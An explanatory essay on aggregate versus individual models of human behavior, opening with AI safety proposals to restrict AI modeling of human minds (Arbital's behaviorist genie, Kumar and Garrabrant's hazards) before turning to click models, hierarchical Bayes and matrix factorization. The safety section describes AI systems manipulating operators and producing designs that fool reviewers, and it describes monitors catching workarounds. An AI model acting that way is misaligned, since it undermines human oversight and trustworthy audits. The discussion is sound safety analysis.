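# Aggregate Statistical Models of User Behavior and Models of Individual Human Minds

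## The proposal to build an AI that does not model human minds

Statistical models of user behavior use records of people's past behavior to predict what people will do. For example, a news site estimates that 4 percent of its visitors will click a headline, and a power company estimates how much electricity a city will use at six in the evening. Models like these are aggregate models, meaning that they make predictions about groups. On its face, a mental model of a person is different because it has parts that represent that person's beliefs, desires or steps of reasoning, and it uses those parts to predict what the person will do.

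The difference between aggregate and individual models matters in AI safety because some researchers have proposed a human-model restriction, a design rule under which an advanced AI must not model human minds, or may do so only with a permitted class of models. They hope that an AI that knows a lot about proteins and metals but very little about people would have fewer means of deceiving the people who run it. Whether aggregate models should be permitted depends on the purpose of the restriction, on which its proponents do not fully agree. Such models seem clearly to qualify, since a tally of clicks does not represent anyone's reasoning.

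### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one such system in detail. Arbital is an online encyclopedia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its pages on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what their makers intend. A behaviorist genie is an AI whose designers have kept it from modeling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders, as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes these orders as tasks that a bounded amount of effort can finish. "Behaviorist" is a loose comparison with B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described how people respond to their surroundings without describing the inner workings of the mind.

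The genie would be barred only from modeling minds. It could understand materials and machines very well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, and the case for building it depends on the claim that it could still achieve something that changes the world's prospects. The restriction would let its designers avoid or at least reduce four dangers that Arbital associates with advanced models of minds. An AI with such models could deceive or manipulate its programmers. It could repeatedly improve its own design. It could reason about a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe in so much detail that the superintelligence's imagined threats begin to steer its behavior. It could also commit mindcrime, Bostrom's term for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's own computations.

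The clearest reason to limit the detail itself in an AI's models of people is mindcrime, the possibility that such models are conscious and can be harmed. Arbital's *Mindcrime: Introduction* compares modeling a person to modeling an airplane. A very rough model of a plane might contain only its shape, its mass and the power of its engines. A model good enough for engineering has to compute the flow of air over the wings, and the more precise its predictions, the more its computations resemble a simulated flight. Similarly, the most accurate predictor of a person, Fred, may have to compute something with the structure of human thinking. That computation may itself be conscious, though it need not be Fred or even human. An AI might run thousands or millions of hypotheses about an unhappy Fred and drop each one as new evidence came in. If programs can be people, some of those hypotheses would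 suffer, and the AI would kill them by dropping them.

Arbital sets two standards for permitted models and gives no example of a model that meets them. In general, the models must clearly not be sapient. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, provided it is still too weak for psychological manipulation. Sapience depends on what a model computes, whereas the power to manipulate depends on how its predictions can be used. A click predictor easily meets the sapience standard. Whether it meets the manipulation standard is an empirical question, since a system can learn which message gets a click without learning why.

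For richer models, even the sapience standard is hard to turn into a test. Yudkowsky's candidate is a nonperson predicate, an automatic check that answers either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The check may answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It must also clear models good enough for the AI's work, since a check that cleared nothing would be useless. Clearing whole families of programs is risky. Arbital's *Mindcrime* notes that even a model of gravity in a solar system could contain a person, because a large enough arrangement of masses could encode a computer, and the computer could encode a person. If designers block the obvious ways of modeling people, the next most accurate way may be a loophole of this kind.

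Arbital sketches two clusters of design. In one, the AI is cleanly built and may modify itself. A built-in mechanism detects when an ordinary modeling problem is turning into a problem about a mind and hands it to the permitted models. In the other, the AI uses known algorithms, does not improve itself, and has abilities that its designers have shaped so that it never becomes very good at modeling people. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, this would require people to continuously monitor the AI's processes and all the problems it is working on. The monitors would also have to catch workarounds. An AI with poor built-in models of people could build better ones outside itself, just as humans built calculators because they could not rewire their brains for arithmetic. Speed is another difficulty. If the AI opened a new human-modeling domain once per second, as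 Arbital imagines, the monitors would have 86,400 cases to check by hand every day.

A permitted class also requires a reliable way to detect every case in which the AI is modeling a human, including when it models anything that humans partly affect. This covers an enormous range of things, such as road traffic, the price of wheat and the level of a reservoir, which all depend on what people decide. Arbital gives the example of a toaster oven. To follow the printed directions, it helps to infer what their writer meant, so even a mundane problem calls for a model of a mind. Alien civilizations would be easier to exclude, because people affect a great deal of what the AI has to predict and no visible aliens do.

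An AI forbidden to model something can also end up building an equivalent of the forbidden model. *Epistemic exclusion*, a companion page on Arbital, discusses an AI that must never know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. Naive solutions would probably lead the AI to build something that is not technically a model of the basement but plays the same role, because doing so improves its predictions about everything else. In a similar puzzle, a very good mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime, but someone then asks the mathematician to multiply 3 by 111. The equivalent for human minds would be a sales-forecasting system whose internal numbers come to function as a description of each customer, though no engineer put such a description in.

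### Four hazards of human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a broader case, asking safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work well without human models. Much safety research has the AI learn a model of human values from stated preferences, observed behavior or approval, instead of writing those values down. Kumar and Garrabrant count these learned models as human models, along with models or imitations of other aspects of human thought or behavior. Their example is "a highly accurate ML model of human yes/no approval" that takes descriptions of outcomes as input.

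Of the hazards it describes, the proposal discusses the loss of independent audits at most length. People's approval of an output is weaker evidence of its quality when the system that produced it has information about what people approve of. In the proposal's example, an AI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments. If the system contains no model of people, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system had only the transit problem to work on. A system that does model people might also produce a good design, but the design may merely suit the reviewers.

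In a hypothetical example, a system proposes 100 designs, 20 of them good, and reviewers approve 18 of the good ones. If nothing in the system is fitted to the reviewers, they might also approve 8 of the 80 bad designs, so 18 of the 26 approved designs, or 69 percent, would be good. If the system models the reviewers and produces designs that please them, they might approve 40 of the bad ones, even though they are just as careful as before. Then only 18 of the 58 approved designs, or 31 percent, would be good.

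Kumar and Garrabrant express this as mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, between the system's outputs and the human judgment that audits them. Leaving out human models does not bring it to zero, because developers who reject a bad-looking design then debug the system, and over many rounds they select for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimize against the reviewers while it runs. Optimizing for a test makes the result less informative, just as an exam score is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student drilled past exams instead of learning the material.

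Implementation errors also do more damage when a system's knowledge is about human preferences. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal about abstract puzzles, the result may be bad, but if the goal refers to what people value, the system would pursue what they most want to avoid. A good psychological model also makes manipulation easier, since it can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant consider human modeling and human manipulation very close "in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people well could produce one that manipulates them. They add that an AI that accurately encodes its users' values gives outsiders something to threaten.

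Kumar and Garrabrant, like Arbital, use "mind crime" to mean the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that a computation happens to create. The last hazard is unexpected agents, which are subsystems that arise inside the system and pursue goals of their own. Humans pursue goals, and a system trying to predict a goal-directed reasoner may end up searching a space of programs that contains other goal-directed reasoners. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling raises this risk only slightly.

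They also observe that the hazards do not all have the same source, which is the part of their argument that matters most for aggregate models. Weaker audits and dangerous bugs come from information about people, in whatever form the system holds it. Mind crime and unexpected agents depend more on the claim that modeling human preferences makes a system more likely to simulate something human-like. An approval predictor that consisted only of correlations between words and yes-votes would be unlikely to be conscious, but it would still contain the information that weakens the audit.

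Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models is hard. The task of designing a transit system contains information about the people who will use it, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. It is also unclear how to specify what one wants from an AI, or how to compete with other AI systems, without human models. They suggest, among other things, favoring research that makes such models less likely to arise by default, for instance by training an AI in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. Developers of the leading AI systems have since trained them on vast amounts of human text instead.

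### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, commented on Arbital's behaviorist genie page that he could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but thought this too unlikely to deserve attention while more urgent questions remained.

His first reason is that such an AI would be much less useful. He wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for safety. That would seem to require that all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed, and that either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. Otherwise somebody would presumably build the more useful, unrestricted system. Arbital accepts much of this premise and calls the restriction very severe, because it rules out several obvious ways of conveying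 to an AI what people want.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over a related point under Arbital's page on task-directed AI. Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well without good predictions about its user, since an order to do no harm seems to involve predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large effects it expected, without predicting what people would think about the long-run impact of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano also held that an AI that guessed its user's instructions could avoid most of the worst outcomes even with quite a weak model of human behavior. For example, it would not need a complete theory of human values to predict that a user will not order their own death.

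If Christiano is right about weak models, how much a restriction on human models would limit AI's usefulness depends heavily on what it permits. Many present-day uses of behavioral data could continue under a rule that allowed demand forecasts, recommender systems and click predictors. If the rule banned these too, it would be far more limiting, and his prediction that nobody would adopt it would be hard to dispute.

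Christiano's other reason is that the restriction does not seem to make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers having an AI more or less under control and then running into trouble because it starts thinking about people. Such a system has a deep fault that will probably cause harm in some other way. This is a strong reply to the worry about manipulation, since nobody should run an AI that would manipulate its operators if it knew how. It is a weaker reply to the argument from audits, which does not assume a hostile aim. Selecting designs for approval is enough to produce ones that look better than they are, just as the student with the past exams can mislead the examiner without wanting to.

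### Whose behavior, and what the model represents

The proposals disagree about plain statistical predictors of behavior. Under Arbital's rule, designers could permit a crude one because it is clearly not sapient and does not model anyone's thoughts. For Kumar and Garrabrant, an accurate predictor of yes/no approval is the standard example of what to avoid. They also see little value in a class of tolerated models in between. They write that to the extent that human modeling is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and to the extent that it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

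A third version of the rule appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, an Alignment Forum post that reproduces a passage of Yudkowsky's fiction. In it, a careful civilization lists its principles for building a limited AI, "the Thing". One of them reads: "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." The passage still allows some modeling of people, since it mentions "hopefully behavioristic" models of the operators, which the AI should keep separate from its engineering work. If the test is predictive accuracy, a mediocre click predictor might pass and an excellent one fail, although the two could use the same equations and differ only in how much data their makers had.

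Some of this disagreement arises because the contrast between "aggregate" models and models of "individual minds" combines two distinctions. A model can forecast the behavior of a group or of one person, and it can represent beliefs and reasoning or only regularities in behavior. All four combinations are possible.

| | Represents regularities in behavior | Represents beliefs and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
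| **Forecasts a group** | A popularity count | A theory of choice fitted to a population |
| **Forecasts one person** | A personal click predictor | A simulation of one person's reasoning |

A popularity count is the simplest model of user behavior. If 400 of the last 10,000 visitors clicked a headline, the forecast is that 400 of the next 10,000 will too, and the calculation doesn't refer to any particular visitor. A personal click predictor takes one visitor's record and returns the probability that this visitor will click, say 0.31. This is a personalized prediction because it is about one identified person, but the formula behind it may be just a weighted sum of past clicks, with no part that represents a belief.

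A theory of choice fitted to a population can represent beliefs and desires without describing any particular person. Suppose a planner assumes that each commuter compares tram and car by a value V = −(fare + c × expected minutes), where c is the price a commuter puts on a minute. For the car, the running cost replaces the fare. The predicted share who take the tram is then exp(V_tram) / (exp(V_tram) + exp(V_car)), and the planner picks the c that best reproduces the city's actual ridership. The model includes a belief, the expected minutes, and a desire, to save time and money. The planner can therefore use it to forecast what happens if commuters come to expect delays that have never occurred.

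*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) proposes GenMinds, a framework for simulating one person's reasoning. A language model interviews the person and extracts the causal links in their answers, for example that surveillance affects the crime rate and the crime rate affects public safety. The system combines these links into a graph and uses it to predict the stance the person would reach given a change, such as more housing near transit. Pooling the links from many interviews produces a map of commonly held beliefs, so the same method can be used for one person or a population.

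It is often clear whether a real system predicts the behavior of groups or individuals, but hard to tell what it represents. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulator that works without interviews or individual training records, so its forecasts are plainly about groups. On held-out questions, its predicted distribution of answers was off by 0.045 in total variation distance, meaning about 4.5 percent of respondents would have to change their answers to match the prediction. Using the national figure as the forecast for every group gave an error of 0.056. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites earlier work on predicting individuals, in which researchers built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the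 people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. These are good personalized predictions, but the score doesn't show whether anything inside the agents represents a belief.

Whether a model is aggregate also does not determine which hazards it poses. Mind crime depends on what the model represents and in how much detail, regardless of whom the forecast is about. The audit problem depends on whether the model predicts the auditors' behavior, and how accurately. A model that predicts only how a twelve-member review board will vote as a body is aggregate, but a transit designer with access to it could still tailor every proposal to the board's predicted vote.

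## Forecasting a population without forecasting any one person

Most aggregate models cover thousands or millions of people, far more than a review board of twelve. At that scale, a model can accurately forecast the group's behavior without containing any information about which members will do what.

### From counts to a total

Suppose a news site wants to predict clicks on its headlines. For each situation it distinguishes, such as "top of the page, daytime", it records how often it displayed a headline and how many of those displays got a click. Dividing clicks by displays gives the response rate for that situation.

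Separate rates work only while there are few situations. Twenty yes-or-no features already make more than a million combinations, and most of these will have few displays or none. Logistic regression gets around this by assuming that each feature multiplies the odds of a click by the same factor wherever it occurs. With two features, the probability of a click is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)))

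Here x₁ is 1 at the top of the page and 0 lower down, x₂ is 1 in the evening and 0 in the daytime, and the b's are weights that the site estimates from its counts. Suppose the estimates are b₀ = −4.6, b₁ = 1.4 and b₂ = 0.3. A headline low on the page in the daytime has a 1.0 percent chance of a click, and one at the top in the evening has a 5.2 percent chance. To forecast total clicks, the site multiplies each probability by the number of displays it plans and adds the results. For an evening with 200,000 displays at the top and 300,000 lower down, the forecast is about 14,400 clicks, or 2.9 percent of displays.

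This calculation uses the click records only as totals. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the weights so that the expected clicks for each feature equal the counted clicks. If evening displays got 9,000 clicks, for example, the fitted click probabilities of all the evening displays must add up to 9,000. The site also needs counts of how often the features occur together, but it doesn't need a record of which displays got the clicks.

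Advertisers have had a practical reason to try this. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (2022) describes a Google proposal under which the Chrome browser would stop advertisers from collecting individual records and give them noisy tables of counts instead. *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition that the advertising company Criteo ran in 2021 to test how well models could learn from such tables. The organizers reduced 88 million ad displays, with 19 features each, to 190 tables, one for every feature and every pair of features. Each table listed counts of displays, clicks and sales, with random noise added to every count to protect individual records.

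They scored the models by log loss, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what happened. Predicting the average click rate every time scored 0.324, and a model trained on all the individual records scored 0.223. The winning team scored 0.229, closing roughly 95 percent of the gap between those two scores. But the contestants also had about 88,000 individual displays with their outcomes, as well as the test displays without outcomes. Diemert and colleagues found this small supplement so important that they thought the industry would need a breakthrough to learn from aggregated data alone.

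Training a model on counts does not by itself make it an aggregate model. The contestants' models in the competition returned a probability for each display, which comes close to a personalized prediction if the features describe the visitor as well as the page.

### A million people at 3 percent

Suppose a model uses only features of the situation and gives each of 1,000,000 people a 0.03 probability of clicking. The expected total is 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000. If the clicks are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 171, so the total will fall within about 340 of the forecast 95 percent of the time, an error of little more than 1 percent. But the model predicts that each person will probably not click, and it can't identify the roughly 30,000 who will. An AI with only this model could plan how many servers the site needs but couldn't choose whom to target.

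The expected total is the same whether everyone clicks on 3 percent of headlines or 30,000 people click on everything and the other 970,000 never click, so the total does not show that each person has a 3 percent chance of clicking. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, give the example of a survey in which 1 percent of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. A few teenagers may have attacks often and most may never have one, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any given teenager has a 1 percent chance of an attack in any two weeks.

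The forecast's precision depends on independence, which means that, once the rate is fixed, one person's click makes nobody else's click more or less likely. Individual surprises then largely cancel out. A shock that everyone shares does not. Suppose that, depending on the day's news, everybody's probability is either 0.027 or 0.033, with equal chances. The expected total is still 30,000, but the actual total will be near 27,000 or near 33,000, and the standard deviation rises to about 3,005, nearly 18 times as much as before. In general, for N people whose common probability p varies from day to day,

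variance of the total = N × average of p(1 − p) + N² × variance of p

The first term comes from individual chance and the second from the shared shock. Because the second grows with the square of N, adding more people doesn't make the shock any smaller relative to the total. The shock is also very hard to see in individual data, because the correlation between any two people's clicks in this example is only about 0.0003.

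An error in the estimated rate has the same effect, because it applies to everyone. If the site estimated the rate as 0.03 from 300 clicks by 10,000 visitors, the standard error of the rate is about 0.0017. For a million people, this produces an uncertainty of about 1,700 clicks, ten times the 171 that comes from individual chance.

### Averages that describe nobody

A group average can also have a shape that nobody in the group has. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. Their average rose smoothly because at each point it mixed learners who had jumped with learners who had not. Real people make a similar jump when they have to discover a simple rule for sorting images. When researchers aligned participants' records at the moment each person mastered the task, average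 accuracy was 56 percent before that moment and 97 percent after it. A model of the smooth curve could accurately forecast what share of a class will answer correctly in the tenth lesson and still be wrong about how every student learns.

Mistaking an average pattern for an individual one can shape theories for a long time. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people get better at recalling a list repeated among other lists, and that the average improvement is gradual. Many concluded that each repetition strengthens the memory a little. Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, analyzed two experiments with about 300 people each, one using colored squares and the other strings of consonants. The averages rose gradually in both, but individuals typically showed no improvement at first and then learned quickly, and many never learned the list.

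Averaging people's choices can mislead in the same way. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes an experiment in which one cluster of participants strongly favored a compromise option, the other clusters favored one extreme or the other, and none resembled the average.

In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out when an average curve has the same shape as the individual curves. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* explains that the shape is preserved if each person's parameters stand alone or multiply something that is the same for everyone. If each person follows y = a + bx + cx², the average is also a quadratic, with the average a, b and c. Averaging curves of the form y = a + b·exp(−cx) changes the shape because c is inside the exponent. According to *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023), averaging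 exponential curves tends to produce a power function, which drops quickly at first and then levels off much more slowly.

Logistic click models also have their parameters inside an exponent. Suppose half of a site's visitors click with probability 0.50 and half with probability 0.01, and a new layout triples everyone's odds of clicking. The probabilities rise to 0.75 and about 0.03, so the overall rate goes from 25.5 to 39.0 percent. The group's overall odds rise by a factor of only 1.87. A logistic regression on the pooled clicks would give this smaller factor, which is correct for the population but understates the change in each visitor's odds.

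Sometimes an average preference poorly predicts even the group's behavior. In *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) consider a recommender whose visitors leave at the first item they dislike. In their example, half of the visitors like category A with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.10, while for category B the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81. B has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.525, but always recommending A yields an average of 9.55 likes per visit, against 4.01 for B, because the visitors who strongly prefer A stay for a long time. A forecast based only on A's average would be 1.1 likes. A correct forecast requires data on how preferences vary across the population, but not a record of any individual.

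The relationship between two behaviors can also differ between a group and an individual. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones, because they have more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how large such differences are. They used six existing data sets, each with repeated measurements of between 63 and 535 people. Most of the measurements were of moods and symptoms, and one set contained heart data. They calculated each correlation both across all the people on one occasion and across all the occasions for one person.

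Simple averages matched for 14 of the 15 variables, but correlations agreed much less well. In one sample, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.75 across people but 0.47 within a person. The correlation between fear and avoidance averaged 0.46 across people and 0.23 within a person. As *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out, a few people even seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. Over all nine comparisons, the individual correlations were spread 2.09 to 4 times as widely as the group ones.

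That ratio is hard to interpret because the group correlations within a sample come from largely the same people on different occasions, so they would vary little in any case. The spread of the individual correlations is better evidence that people differ. For mood and loss of pleasure, the individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23. Chance alone would produce about 0.07 with some 130 observations per person, so most of the spread reflects real differences between people. The group correlation may be higher partly because the sample combined 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people, and patients who score high on both symptoms raise the correlation across people.

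Fisher and colleagues argue that group findings carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic, meaning that it is the same for everyone and stable over time. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that this condition is too strict. Once researchers control for how people differ, a group result may hold for individuals who are alike in those respects. This seems right, but researchers can make this correction from a table of counts only if the table records the relevant differences.

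### Forecasting a change

The limits described so far come from aggregation. Records of the same people over time would show who clicks often and who learns suddenly, without any theory of why, but they would not be enough to forecast what happens when the site changes.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) used data from Microsoft's search engine Bing to study whether a strong ad at the top of the results page helps or hurts the ad below it. Bing already had a model that estimated each ad's chance of a click, so they compared how often users clicked the second ad when the estimate for the top ad was high and when it was low.

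| | All pages | Second ad has a low estimate | Second ad has a high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top ad has a low estimate** | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| **Top ad has a high estimate** | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad did better below a strong ad, but it did worse within each column for its own estimate. This is probably because people who want to buy something click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up ads with high estimates. Splitting the pages by the second ad's estimate removes some of this effect, but another unmeasured cause could reverse the result again. Bottou and colleagues could look at individual pages, so aggregation is not the source of the problem.

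A more accurate click model could even have made the system worse. If it lowered the estimates for second ads on commercial searches, Bing would move more of those ads to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them, and would probably lose clicks and money.

Forecasts for new situations have a similar weakness. The logistic formula returns a probability for any combination of features, even one the site has never displayed, but that probability is reliable only to the extent that each feature has the same effect everywhere. The counts also depend on what the system displayed. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, note that users can respond only to items they see, so an item without clicks may be unpopular or may not have been seen. The recommender then learns from these responses which items to display next.

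A randomized experiment can measure the effect of a change without individual forecasts. If a site shows a new layout to a random half of its visitors, and their click rate is 3.4 percent compared with 3.0 percent for the other half, the layout probably caused the difference, because visitors were assigned at random. The result is an average effect, which may not hold for any particular visitor. According to Bottou and colleagues, a typical experiment takes a couple of months and requires a working version of the change, and it is probably impossible to randomize users and advertisers at the same time.

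Even a successful experiment does not show why people respond. Explaining that takes a theory of what they believe and want, and such a theory can be about a population. The tram model described earlier is one example, and its forecasts are only as good as its assumptions about how commuters value time and money. An AI allowed to use only aggregate models could therefore still know a great deal about what makes people respond, without knowing who will respond.

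## How data pooled from many people yields a prediction about one

An aggregate forecast becomes a personalized prediction when the model also uses one person's record. The record can be very short, because the model has learned from many other people what such a record usually means.

### Two types of visitor

Suppose a video site has found that 70 percent of its visitors click on a documentary with probability 0.2, and the other 30 percent with probability 0.6. The click rate for the whole population is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, which is also the best forecast for a visitor the site knows nothing about. One visitor then sees five documentaries and clicks on four of them. The chance of exactly this sequence of clicks is 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.05184 for the second type and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.00128 for the first. Bayes' rule weights each chance by how common the type is:

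P(second type | record) = (0.3 × 0.05184) / (0.3 × 0.05184 + 0.7 × 0.00128) ≈ 0.95

The forecast for this visitor's next documentary is therefore 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.58. The site has revised only its estimate of which type this visitor is. It still assumes the same two types in the same proportions across the population.

The site can replace the record with a single number, the odds that the visitor is the second type. Before the first documentary, those odds are 3 to 7. Each click triples them, because the second type is three times as likely to click, and each skip halves them. The current odds are the visitor's user state, meaning the numbers that a system stores or computes to summarize one person's history.

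These individual forecasts still average out to the population's click rate. After one documentary, the forecast is 0.425 for the 32 percent who clicked and 0.271 for the 68 percent who didn't, which averages to 0.32. The expected total is the same, but the site can now identify which visitors are more likely to click.

As with the headlines, the overall click rate doesn't show whether there are two types of visitor or everyone clicks with probability 0.32, in which case one person's record would be worthless for forecasting. To tell these possibilities apart, the site has to observe several choices by the same person. If it shows three documentaries to each of 10,000 visitors, it can expect these numbers:

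| Documentaries clicked | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two types of visitor** | 3,776 | 3,552 | 1,968 | 704 |
| **Everyone clicks with probability 0.32** | 3,144 | 4,439 | 2,089 | 328 |

If the site assumes there are exactly two types, it can work out the size of each type and both click rates from the four counts in the first row. The counts don't identify anyone, but a model fitted to them can make a personalized prediction from one visitor's record.

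### Hierarchical models

With only two types, the forecast can never go above 0.6, even for a visitor who has clicked on 40 of 50 documentaries. A hierarchical model can avoid this by giving each person their own click rate and describing the population by the distribution of those rates. If this is a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, the forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = n/(n + s) × the person's own rate + s/(n + s) × the population's rate

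Here n is the number of documentaries the site has shown the person, and s is larger when people are more alike. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the two-type population has an s of about 5.5. With that value, the forecast is 0.55 for the visitor with four clicks out of five and 0.75 for the one with 40 out of 50. If people hardly differed, s would be very large and the site would be right to ignore individual records.

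For choices between products that differ in several ways, economists and marketing researchers often use a hierarchical model called mixed logit. It resembles the tram model described earlier, in which every commuter put the same price c on a minute, except that c would now vary from commuter to commuter. A person with taste weights β chooses an option with attributes xᵢ with probability exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ), where the sum runs over all the options. The analyst first uses everybody's choices to estimate θ, the parameters of the distribution of tastes in the population, g(β | θ). Bayes' rule then gives the likely tastes of a person who has made the choices y:

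h(β | y, θ) = P(y | β) × g(β | θ) / P(y | θ)

P(y | β) is the probability that someone with tastes β would make those choices, and P(y | θ) is the average of that probability over the population. The calculation is the same as in the documentary example, but with a continuous range of tastes instead of two types. The method is still in use. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design* (2025), for example, applies a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes to competition between products.

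Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, measured how much a person's earlier choices improve a forecast of their next one. They used a survey in which 361 residential electricity customers each made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical suppliers, which differed in price, contract length and how familiar the company was. They estimated the population's tastes from all the choices except each customer's last one, then forecast the last one. Using only the population's tastes, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the customer actually chose, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised the average to 0.50.

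The forecast improved for 260 customers and worsened for the other 101, by averages of 0.25 and 0.11 respectively. Revelt and Train suggest several reasons. The survey's designers made the choices quite different from each other, so a customer's earlier answers might reveal little about the trade-off in the last one. The model also left out attributes that didn't seem to matter to customers in general but may have mattered to a few. And some people may choose inconsistently. On the other hand, the customers answered all the questions in one sitting, so their tastes had no time to change. The improvement might be smaller for real purchases made months apart.

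The individual estimates can differ a lot from the average and suggest preferences that the population's tastes alone would not. Most customers disliked long contracts, but the first customer in the data set seemed to want one. The third seemed to prefer a well-known outside company to the local utility, and Revelt and Train call this customer "a prime target for capture" by such a company.

Each additional recorded choice adds less information about a customer's tastes than the one before. In a simulation with known tastes, the average error in a customer's estimated taste weights was 0.8 with no recorded choices, about 0.72 after one, 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty. Even one choice can still be valuable. According to *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, choosing coupons for each household based on a single purchase brings in 50 percent more net revenue than sending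 coupons to everyone. With a fairly short purchase history, the gain can be 2.5 times that from sending them to everyone.

### Matrix factorization

Mixed logit uses attributes that an analyst has listed in advance, such as price or contract length. Matrix factorization infers the attributes from people's behavior. It became well known through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how viewers would rate films. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, which draws on their winning entries, write the predicted rating of item i by user u as

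r = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ·pᵤ

The first three terms are a baseline. In their example, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more, and Joe is a critical viewer who tends to give 0.3 less, so the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The last term, the inner product of the item's vector qᵢ and the user's vector pᵤ, describes how well the user and item match. Each vector is a list of numbers, usually 20 to 100 of them, and the inner product is the sum you get by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

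Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a viewer called Ana has rated two films. She gave the first film, whose vector is (1, 0), 1.2 stars more than the baseline. She gave the second, whose vector is (0, 1), 0.6 stars less. The vector (1.2, −0.6) would reproduce her ratings exactly, but two ratings are weak evidence, so the system also penalizes large numbers. It chooses the p₁ and p₂ that minimize

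(1.2 − p₁)² + (−0.6 − p₂)² + λ(p₁² + p₂²)

With λ = 0.2, the result is (1.0, −0.5). A third film has the vector (0.8, −0.6), so the inner product is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1. If Ana's baseline for that film is 3.4 stars, the forecast is 3.4 + 1.1 = 4.5 stars.

Ana has never seen the third film, so its vector must come from other people's ratings. The system starts with arbitrary vectors, goes through the known ratings one at a time, and slightly adjusts the user's and the film's vectors to reduce the error in predicting each one. Alternatively, it can hold all the user vectors fixed while it solves for the film vectors, then do the reverse, and repeat. In effect, Ana gets a high predicted rating because people who shared her opinion of the first two films tended to like the third. Once the film vectors are fixed, a user's vector depends only on that user's ratings, so the system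 can calculate a vector for a new user without changing the film vectors.

For a viewer without any ratings, only the penalty remains, and it makes every number in the vector zero. The forecast then falls back to μ + bᵢ, which is roughly the average rating people give that item. The penalty has the same role as the population's distribution of tastes in a hierarchical model, since it keeps the forecast near the average until the person's own ratings justify moving it. According to lecture slides from UC San Diego, such a model is close to useless for a new user unless it has other information, such as the user's age or location.

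The designers choose how many dimensions the vectors have, but not what each one measures. *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the dimensions need not match any property of items or trait of users that people would recognize. Koren and colleagues did find the two most important dimensions in the Netflix data easy to recognize, though. One ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to mainstream ones that follow a formula. But they also warn that some dimensions can be "completely uninterpretable".

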